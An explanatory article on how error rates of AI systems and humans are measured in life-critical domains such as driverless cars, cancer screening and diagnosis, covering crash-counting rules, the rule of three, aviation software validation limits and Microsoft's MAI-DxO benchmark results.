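# How reliable AI is in life-critical tasks, and whether machines are more objective than people

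## What counts as an error, and how human error is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes part in life-critical tasks, where a single mistake can kill or seriously injure someone. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, programs look for cancers in scans, hospitals use software to help decide which emergency patient a doctor should see first, and armed forces use AI to help pick targets. People ask whether these machines make fewer errors than the drivers, doctors and soldiers they assist or replace, and whether machines decide more objectively than people do.

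Neither question can be answered without defining an error. An error rate is the number of errors of a stated kind divided by a stated amount of exposure, and it needs a human benchmark, the error rate of particular people working in particular conditions. A driverless taxi's errors are crashes, most naturally counted per mile. The count could include crashes that only scrape a kerb, or be limited to those that injure a pedestrian. The benchmark could be every driver in the city, including drunk and exhausted ones, or a sober professional. A program that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm about a healthy breast. Its errors are counted per patient, and the benchmark could be one radiologist, two who must agree, or nobody at all in a place without a radiologist.

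The rule for counting crashes can decide whether people or machines look safer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, began with 977 incidents that companies running highly automated cars had reported to the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

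When only police-reportable crashes are counted, Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, had 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Only 17% to 19% of Waymo's incidents met the police test, so including the minor ones raises its rate to about 7, which is worse than the human figure. But the human figure omits crashes that drivers didn't report, which are around half of the total according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Including those doubles the human rate to about 8, which is worse than Waymo's. This arithmetic is rough, and a driver's unreported dent is not equivalent to a taxi's scraped undercarriage, but the ranking changes twice depending only on which crashes are counted.

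### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a machine part or all of a decision. The machine can advise a person who decides, act while a person watches and stands ready to step in, or act alone.

For cars, the engineering body SAE International has a finer scale. IIHS explains that at Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. General Motors and Ford sell such systems. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching in specified conditions, though someone must still sit in the driver's seat and respond when the car prompts them. Level 4 needs no human supervision within its operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds and weather its makers designed and tested it for. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Level 5, driving anywhere in any conditions, does not exist yet.

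A hospital can use the same scan program at any of the three degrees: it can mark suspicious spots for a radiologist, reorder the queue while a radiologist still reads every scan, or clear normal-looking scans that no person ever sees. What needs to be measured depends on which of these the program does. If it only advises, the error rate that matters to the patient is that of the program and radiologist together. People sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice (automation bias), so a good score for the program alone doesn't show how well the two will perform together.

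It also matters how a machine gets its behaviour. In conventional automation, engineers write the rules by hand, such as one that sounds a warning when an aircraft's speed falls below a set value. When the system fails, an investigator can usually find the rule and see what its writer overlooked. Learned AI gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers show a program many thousands of scans with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit. The program can learn to detect tumours even though nobody could write down what a tumour looks like, but nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will do with a scan unlike the ones it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch between development cases and real-world cases "distribution shift". Hand-written rules meet unforeseen cases too. Unlike most human workers, all copies of either kind of machine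 share the same flaws, so one situation can make every copy fail (a common-cause failure). Many real systems combine learned parts that recognise objects with hand-written limits on what the machine may do next.

### Misses, false alarms and deaths

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test or reader catches. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Neither number is enough on its own, because a program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that flags nobody has a specificity of 100%. Most programs that read scans produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people.

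Adding the two kinds of error together makes things worse. The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have cancer. Assume also that one in five missed cancers leads to a death that prompt treatment would have prevented, and that no one dies of a false alarm.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | Deaths |
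|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 2 |
| Program | 30 | 198 | 228 | 70% | 98% | 6 |
| Passing everyone as healthy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The program makes less than a quarter as many errors as the human reader but causes three times as many deaths. Doing nothing, which amounts to calling everyone healthy, makes the fewest errors because cancer is rare, but it causes the most deaths. Ranking the three by accuracy therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by lives saved.

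The program could still be useful. It raises 792 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more cancers, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is less than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would think that about cancer, but it might be the right view for a mild condition with a dangerous follow-up test. Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error requires a judgement about severity, which can't be made by counting errors alone.

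### Where human error rates come from

The benchmark for human drivers comes mostly from accident records, as the number of crashes divided by an estimate of miles driven. This rate misses unreported crashes, and it averages over all drivers, who can be impaired or drowsy, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out when the Waymo comparison appeared. A machine could beat that average and still do worse than a rested, sober driver. The records make it hard to separate these groups, and the federal mileage figures that Teoh and colleagues used don't even separate day from night. Researchers can add an estimate of unreported crashes, or count only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, which leaves few cases. They can also use insurance claims or recordings from instrumented cars, but these data are harder to get or cover only one place and period.

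In medicine, the usual way to measure error is chart review, in which doctors search patients' files for diagnoses that someone should have made sooner. The reviewers know how each case turned out, which makes missed clues look more obvious than they were. They also see only what someone wrote down.

The best-known American estimate of the harm builds on published rates of this kind. A team led by David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins University took the yearly numbers of major vascular events (6.0 million), infections (6.2 million) and cancers (1.5 million) in the United States, and multiplied the number of cases of each disease by error and harm rates from the literature. On average, 11.1% of cases involved a diagnostic error and 4.4%, or about 600,000 people, ended in serious harm. The team then scaled this up to all diseases and estimated that 795,000 Americans die or are permanently disabled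 each year, the figure given in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error*.

The figure of 795,000 patients is an estimate, and the team gave a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. More conservative assumptions lowered the total to 549,000, which is below the bottom of that range. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million. The order of magnitude is therefore probably right, but any more precise figure is uncertain.

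For comparing machines with doctors, the national total is less useful than the error rates for individual diseases, which vary widely. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker says that doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks and 17.5% of strokes. A program that missed 5% of each would miss more than three times as many heart attacks as doctors do, but less than a third as many strokes.

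Repeat readings measure only how consistent readers are. A researcher gives the same scans to two readers, or to the same reader some weeks apart, and sees how often the answers agree. Some of that agreement is chance. Two people who each flag a random tenth of the scans will agree on 82% of them by luck (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If the two readers actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Even readers with a perfect kappa can be wrong, since they can share a blind spot.

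Nuclear engineers had to plan for accidents so rare that there were no records to count, so they used human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of a human mistake from the parts of a task. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out one such method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which splits a job into steps. The analyst looks up a nominal error probability for each step, adjusts it for stress and other conditions, and then accounts for dependence, meaning that one mistake makes the next more likely. Dependence is a problem for anyone who relies on a second check, whether by a person or a machine. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge once in 100 times, and so would a colleague checking the reading. If their errors were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 times. For high dependence, THERP puts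 the checker's chance of missing an error that has already happened at (1 + N) / 2, where N is the checker's own error probability. That is about one half in this case, so both fail about once in 200 times.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst picks the nearest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal probability P₀, and raises it for every condition that makes errors likelier:

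P = P₀ × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the maximum factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and a is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. A routine, practised, rapid task has a starting error rate of 0.02. Shortage of time has an m of 11, and at a = 0.4 it multiplies the rate by 5. Inexperience has an m of 3, and at a = 0.5 it doubles the rate. Together, the two conditions raise the rate to 0.2, or one error in five attempts.

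Every *a* in that sum is someone's judgement. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's lasting weaknesses. The methods are good for finding which step of a procedure is most likely to go wrong, but a number like 0.2 is a very uncertain benchmark for a machine to beat.

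### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

One statistic about human error has had more influence than all of these methods. Between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent researchers to crash scenes while the cars were still there. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, had police on the scene and an ambulance on its way, and damaged at least one light passenger vehicle enough to need towing. The researchers treated each crash as a simple chain of events and normally recorded one "critical reason" for it, the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable.

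NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a brief on 5,470 of these crashes, attributes the critical reason to a driver in 94% (±2.2 points), a vehicle in 2%, and the road or weather in 2%; the rest were unknown. Of the driver reasons, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11% were poor handling. The brief warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. The researchers inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed hidden defects.

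A case from the 2008 report illustrates the warning. A 26-year-old woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan in the rain, on a curve where the highway narrowed from four lanes to three. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. She felt the back end slip, lost control and hit the barrier. The researchers noted the bald tyres, the rain and the wet road as associated factors, and coded the critical reason as a driver decision error, too fast for conditions. That coding isn't exactly wrong, but new tyres or a different road might have prevented the crash, and the 94% figure doesn't reflect either possibility.

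Officials soon dropped the caveat. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported that NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, applied the number to fatal crashes in January 2016, though the survey had sampled tow-away crashes of all severities. Federal and state transport officials later said that 94% of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, called that use of the figure dangerous. NHTSA took it off its website within days. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy argued that citing the number excuses road designers, carmakers and regulators, and that the self-driving industry had used it to say "Our car will just fix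 it". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the notice for a hearing on self-driving cars, still attributes about 94% of all crashes to human error, then immediately mentions the lives that automation could save.

Even a correct 94% would not support that step, because it is a share of crashes and a benchmark needs a rate per mile. If every car drove itself, the drivers' share would fall to zero however many people died. A machine might also make the same mistake in the driver's place. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how researchers tried to allow for this, using more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. They concluded that automation might prevent only about a third of them if it drove too much like people. They counted as preventable the crashes that came purely from failures of perception (24%) and those with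 an incapacitated driver (10%). An industry consortium replied that the figure rises to 72% if the cars also never speed or break traffic law, in a statement carried by Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*. The two figures come from the same crashes but rest on different assumptions about how companies will program their cars.

Other industries have estimates similar in kind to the 94% figure. In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) collect estimates that attribute 70% to 90% of accidents in complex systems, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, to human error. They note that the share depends on how each study defines and calculates it.

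### Four things people mean by "objective"

The word "objective" causes as much trouble as "error", because people use it for at least four different properties.

"Objective" can mean consistent, so that the same case gets the same answer on Monday morning and on Friday night. Fixed software is usually consistent and people usually aren't, which is one reason a simple formula can predict better than an expert. But a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in two ways. A consistent program can also be wrong, for example by missing a certain kind of tumour every time.

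"Objective" can mean accurate, in that the answers match the facts. The majority vote of a panel of doctors who disagree over every scan may be right more often than a program that always gives the same answer for the same scan.

"Objective" can also mean impartial between groups. A program might be right for 96% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of a hospital's intake, but for only 80% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 94.4%, which looks excellent, yet the smaller group's error rate would be five times as high. This could happen without anyone intending it, simply because the program was trained on too few examples from the smaller group.

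The last meaning of "objective" is free of self-interest. A doctor reading a scan may fear a lawsuit or want to go home early, and a driver may not report a dent in order to protect an insurance premium. A scan program or a car has no such motives. But a person chose the program's cut-off, and a seller who loses customers over false alarms has a reason to set it high. The program's results can therefore reflect the interests of someone the patient never meets.

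## How much testing it takes to show that a system is safe

Counting errors is a good way to test a system when errors are common. If a program misses one cancer in ten, testing it on a few hundred patients with cancer is enough to show that error rate. Fatal errors are usually much rarer, and a new machine may run for years before its first one. A record with no deaths could mean that the machine is very safe, or only that it hasn't run long enough for a fatal error to occur.

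Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record is worth. Suppose that every operation of some kind has the same chance p of killing the patient, and that one patient's fate doesn't affect the next one's. The chance that n patients in a row all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a run of luck this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

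p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, which is much less reassuring than "zero mortality" sounds.

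The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record this long would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

### Road deaths

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this rate as the human benchmark for driverless cars. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and in 2016 no known fleet was that big. The benchmark is still about right, since NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10,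 down from 1.19 in 2024.

Suppose a fleet has driven 220 million miles without a death. The 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3 / 220 million, or 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars could still be up to 25% deadlier than the average human driver. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 2.4 deaths over the same distance, with about a 9% chance of causing none (e^−2.4). The record is good evidence that the cars aren't much worse than people, because at twice the human death rate the chance of no deaths falls below 1%.

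Driving 220 million miles without a death is weak evidence of how much safer self-driving cars are than human drivers. Cars with half the human death rate would have a 30% chance of such a record, and cars with a tenth of the human rate would have a 79% chance, so the record is compatible with both. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars at least halve the death rate would take 550 million miles without a death. A single death would also change the result a lot. After one death in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 4.7/n, so one death in 220 million miles would raise the bound to about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate.

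An upper bound on the death rate is not a forecast, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends using everything known beforehand. A car that has driven 10 million miles without a death has an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Hardly anyone who had watched it drive competently would expect a rate that high, and a regulator who planned on that number might reject a car that would save lives.

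### Proving an improvement

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The random scatter in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. That margin falls to 20% at 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years.

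Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still. If the human rate is λ₀ and the cars' true rate is λ, the distance needed is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For cars that are truly 20% safer than people, n is 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

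Their results for less severe events are much more manageable. The human benchmarks, per 100 million miles, are in the column headings.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than people's, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
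| 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these distances are optimistic, because the calculation assumes the human rate is fixed and exactly known. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design, which could keep improving while a test runs. The benchmark also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Leaving them out lowers the benchmark and raises the mileage needed to show that a driverless car matches it.

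### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each critical system on an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in any given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

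By the rule of three, demonstrating the target directly would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers a stricter case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so with one copy on test, the expected wait for a first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, the wait is still 114 years, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

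Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what someone with no previous knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. On their model, the program has an even chance of running for at least another t hours before it first fails. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justifies expecting about a thousand more. An observer could justifiably expect a million hours after such a short test only if they already believed that before the test began.

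Even when bugs are fixed as tests find them, showing that a system is safe enough for life-critical use still takes too long to be practical. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs, on the generous assumption that their rate of improvement would continue. They calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

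So engineers rely mostly on design and analysis to support the claim that a system meets aviation's target. They can measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often the whole system will. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and an aircraft carries three, any one of which can do the job. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a trillion hours. Separate power supplies and housings help keep the failures independent. Engineers also trace the effects of each way a part could fail, and they prefer small changes to proven designs.

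This works for parts that wear out or break, but all three computers share any design error. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the software and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard to handle, so different programmers get them wrong. Butler and Finelli also show that testing could easily miss this problem. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a joint failure should occur about once in 10 billion hours. The real figure could be once in 10 million hours, and a hundred years of testing would most likely not produce a single joint failure.

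DO-178, the aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters concluded that they couldn't trust the available methods of estimating such a figure. It gives guidelines for good development practice and documentation instead. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, this meant requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then accepting insufficient evidence. Some engineers have used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that it makes little sense to demand a proof that nobody can supply. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini were unconvinced, and complained that the industry still had little hard evidence that the recommended practices work.

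Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also say they did not set a universal limit, since a nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code while air traffic control needs an enormous network. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, designers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them to add separate safety mechanisms instead of relying on extremely reliable software.

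### Why learned systems are harder to test

The rule of three applies only if test conditions match conditions of use, the system stays the same, and the trials are independent. These requirements are harder to meet with learned systems.

The first requirement fails under distribution shift. Suppose 1% of the fleet's 220 million clean miles, or 2.2 million, were in snow. The upper bound for snow alone is then 136 deaths per 100 million miles. If the company opens in a city where a fifth of all driving is in snow, the old record can't rule out 27 deaths per 100 million miles there from snowy driving alone, about 25 times the human average. The true rate is probably far lower, but showing that requires evidence other than the mileage.

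When only the mix of familiar cases changes, testers can calculate the new average error rate from the separate rates for each kind of case. For example, a scan program that misses 5% of large tumours and 30% of small ones would miss 10% overall in a clinic where 80% of tumours are large, but 25% in a screening programme where 80% are small. Testers can't make this correction for a kind of case that was missing from the tests, such as images from a new make of scanner. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test ordinary software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and a learned program is even harder to inspect.

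Updates undermine the second requirement. If the company released ten versions of its driving software over those 220 million miles, with equal mileage for each, the current version has driven only 22 million miles without a death, and the upper bound on its death rate is about 14 per 100 million miles. Pooling all ten versions assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining can be worse than editing a rule because it can change many of the program's internal numbers at once. A car retrained to handle cyclists better might handle pushchairs worse. Developers rerun old test cases after each update to catch such changes, but the tests cover only situations that someone has thought to include.

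Crashes are not independent when every car shares a flaw. Suppose two fleets have 10,000 cars each, and each car drives 100 miles a day, so each fleet drives 365 million miles a year. Both fleets average 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or about four deaths a year each. In the first fleet, the deaths come from unrelated crashes that kill one person each. In the second, they all come from one software flaw. About once every ten years, a rare event triggers the flaw in many cars on the same day, and 40 people die.

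| | Unrelated crashes | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a year without a death | 2% | 90% |
| Deaths on the worst day | 1, occasionally 2 | 40 |

Over ten years, the first fleet has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a day with three deaths. Yet the second would look far better in a one-year test. Nine times out of ten, it would finish with 365 million miles without a death, more than the 275 million needed under the rule of three, and an upper bound of 0.82 deaths per 100 million miles. That bound would be wrong, because the miles aren't independent trials. The strength of the evidence depends on how many chances the triggering event has had to occur. Ruling out a trigger as frequent as once a decade takes about 30 years without one, however many cars are in the fleet.

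Human drivers are closer to the first fleet, although an icy morning can cause many crashes at once. Systems that share a flaw can also have an excellent record. Littlewood and Strigini note that telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Ways around the mileage problem

The most obvious way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would require about a million miles of driving, or 10,000 miles each for a hundred cars. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when no one is driving.

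Using crash rates to estimate how many deaths a driverless car would cause assumes that its crashes are about as deadly as a person's. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, people have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car that had half as many crashes, each twice as likely to kill, would cause just as many deaths. It might, for instance, avoid nearly all parking scrapes but occasionally fail to brake at high speed. Injury crashes are a better proxy than all crashes because they are closer in severity to fatal ones, but measuring them reliably takes more miles of driving and still relies on a weaker form of the same assumption.

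Simulation lets developers run a driving program through millions of virtual journeys and repeat a dangerous situation with small variations. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made far more testing possible since 1993, but say that confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including the part that judges whether each response was correct. The simulation also has to include the situations that kill people, at roughly the right frequency, with realistic sensor readings and realistic behaviour from other road users. If it leaves out the situations behind a tenth of real deaths, a perfect score over a trillion virtual miles is no evidence that the program handles those situations safely.

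Another approach is to release the system in stages and monitor the results. In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks instead of 12 years, and called widespread deployment "the true test". Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with regulations designed to change as the results come in. A small first stage limits the damage from a very bad system. A hundred cars driving around the clock cover about 22 million miles a year, so even at ten times the human death rate they would cause about 2.4 deaths, with a 91% chance of at least one death to warn of the problem. This does not settle whether the public should accept that risk before there is proof. Staged release also depends on someone recording the failures and being able to halt the expansion in time, and on the later stages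 resembling the earlier ones. A flaw that occurs once in ten years will probably not appear in any pilot.

A safety case uses these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, at speeds below 45 miles per hour and when there is no snow. The developer would break this into smaller claims, such as that the car won't start in snow, detects pedestrians at night, and stops safely when a sensor fails. Test results, simulations or design analysis would then support each one. Reviewers can challenge any step of this argument, which they couldn't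 do if they had only the total miles driven.

The argument is only as good as its list of hazards and the judgement of the people who weigh the evidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will probably always play a part. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the failure probability an expert has to allow for. Suppose she is 99% sure that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, but has no idea how it performs if she is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so she has to allow for an overall failure probability of about 1% (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001), roughly a hundred times her original figure. Claiming one failure in a million with the same confidence would hardly change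 that result. To reduce it, she needs evidence that addresses her 1% doubt, perhaps from a second team that searches for hazards the first one missed.

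## Test cases: how AI models score against professionals

Fatal errors by cars and aircraft are too rare to count quickly, but wrong diagnoses are common, at least on difficult cases. Researchers can take a few hundred old cases, hide the final diagnosis, and see how often a doctor and a program each find it. With 300 cases they can measure a score to within about six percentage points, and a wrong answer harms no one. AI models now beat doctors on several tests of this kind, some by a wide margin, but they do surprisingly badly on other tests.

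### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, *Science* published results for the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that works towards a diagnosis one question or test at a time. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, which were more ordinary, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

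Most older tests gave a model the whole case at once, often with a list of answers to choose from. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Lapid quotes an objection from Dominic King, whose team at Microsoft is developing the tool: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the same system, describes a test in which the doctor or program has to find the information. Each case comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood, and scans show cloudy patches in his lungs. The doctor or program can ask a question, order a test, or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper,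 holds the full case file and releases findings only in reply to specific requests, such as an order for a complete blood count rather than "blood work".

At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test the patient never had, which hinted that the test would not help find the diagnosis. The researchers then had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compares each final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay much the same. When physicians scored 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with o3 on only five and thought it had been too strict on four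 of those.

MAI-DxO consists mostly of instructions that make an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks the tests that best separate them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel debates until it agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis.

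The table shows how much this panel adds on the difficult cases. The o3 scores come from the 2025 preprint. The other scores come from two press accounts of the *Science* paper, one by UA.News (*Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*) and one by Inc. Russia.

| Model | Alone | In MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on the budget |
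| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |

The panel helped every model, but GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt already scored more than twice as high as the physicians. The panel made no clear difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Most of the lead over doctors therefore comes from the underlying model, which anyone can use, rather than Microsoft's additions.

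The researchers also priced the tests that each side ordered, using a large American health system's price list and adding $300 for each visit. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,397 a case, or 85.5% at $7,184, while the physicians spent $2,963. In the newer version, the bill was about $8,400 a case with GPT-5 alone and about $3,000 less with the panel. Microsoft says its system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'. If that refers to the same runs, the physicians in the newer study spent over $10,000 a case, more than three times as much as those in 2025. These are estimated prices for simulated tests, so they are weak evidence of what a hospital would save.

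### What the physicians were allowed to use

The human benchmark also changed between the two versions. According to eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, the 21 British and American physicians in the 2025 version worked without references, digital tools or colleagues. They got 20% right. In the newer study, physicians could use textbooks and the internet, and got 36%. Differences between the two groups of doctors may explain part of that rise, but looking things up probably helped. Microsoft still tested only generalists working alone, although specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard. A cardiologist might well have beaten the generalists on the heart cases, though covering all 304 cases would take a large panel of specialists.

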